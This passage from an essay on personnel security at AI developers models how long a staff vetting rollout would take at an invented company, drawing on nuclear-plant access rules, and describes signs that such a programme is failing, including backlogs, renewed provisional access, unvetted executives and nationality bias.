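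All 300 employees have provisional access from the day of the notice. Their critical operations need two-person approval, and their logs are reviewed more closely. The company limits provisional access to 180 days, the maximum the NRC guide set for temporary access at nuclear plants. The 180 days end in week 32, two weeks after the last inquiry should end. Anyone whose file is still open then has to work under escort or do other work.

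The lower tiers keep their ordinary access under exemptions that end after week 52 for the middle tier and after week 65 for the lowest. The team finishes its last inquiry in week 62, and the last appeal ends about four weeks later, so the rollout takes roughly 15 months.

Top-tier employees wait an average of 18 weeks from the start of the project to their check. If the company had checked all 5,000 people in random order, the average wait would have been 34 weeks.

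The number of interviewers matters just as much. With eight interviewers, the top tier's routine checks would end in week 30 and its inquiries in week 36, a month past the limit on provisional access. The whole round would last until week 78. If the company used the SL5 draft's 13-month interval, the first top-tier employees would be due for a recheck in week 69, before the lowest tier's first checks were finished.

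At the salaries Reuters reported for counterintelligence staff, 12 interviewers would cost between $2.4 million and $6 million a year. That is no more than the assumed cost of losing two researchers, so a developer has little reason to save money by employing only eight.

### Signs of failure

A growing backlog is the easiest problem to see. The company should compare the number of files it opens and closes each week, and track the age of the oldest open one. Small planning errors add up quickly. For example, if each routine check in the invented company's middle tier took six hours instead of four, the team would need another eight weeks.

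Nuclear plants have to withdraw a worker's access when a recheck is overdue, and keep it withdrawn until the recheck is complete. If an AI developer adopted this rule, its managers would demand more interviewers instead of ignoring the delay. But interviewers would also be tempted to clear difficult cases just to meet the deadline. The eCFR text requires an audit of a plant's whole programme about every two years, and a developer whose interviewers were under this pressure would need one sooner.

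A low number of flags should not reassure the auditors, because a tired team that had stopped asking follow-up questions would produce the same number. Delaney and colleagues would count it as evidence of safety where vetting is thorough, but they warn that foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class personnel security. Auditors could slip a few invented files with known discrepancies into the queue and count how many the team notices. This would measure only how well the team reads files, but most developers have no measurement.

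Provisional access can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. A manager may ask for another month because a project is nearly finished, then ask again. The NRC guide called back-to-back temporary authorisations a misuse of its rule. A developer should count renewals and treat a second one for the same person as a fault in the programme, even if that person did nothing wrong.

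Founders and senior researchers are the most likely to remain unvetted, because their assistants postpone the interview or nobody on the security team wants to ask a founder about a foreign investor. The company can find these gaps by comparing its access lists with its records of completed checks, and can send the board the names of anyone who has access but hasn't been vetted. An outside firm that reports to the board could then check the executives.

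A board also has to act on what it learns. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI employees took their security concerns to top leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. It may help to have directors with security experience, and Constantin notes that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency. But the simplest protection is a rule that an executive's access lapses on the same day as anyone else's.

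The hardest failure to detect is a programme whose outcomes follow nationality instead of conduct. Suppose 120 of the 300 people in the top tier were born abroad, and five of the six flagged employees are among them. If flags fell at random, five or more would be in that group about 4% of the time. This is a reason to look at the files, but it doesn't prove bias, because people born abroad have more foreign contacts to examine.

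A better test is to give different adjudicators copies of the same file with only the name and birthplace changed. If they restrict one version more often, they are reacting to the name or birthplace rather than to the person's contacts, money or travel.

Delays can also depend on nationality. A nuclear plant that vets someone without a seven-year credit history in the United States has to document its attempts to get financial information from abroad. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists equivalent screening for foreign citizens among its unsolved problems. An engineer from Lagos or Chengdu may spend months on provisional access because an office abroad hasn't answered a letter. The developer should record how long each group waits and decide in advance what other evidence it will accept when a record never arrives.
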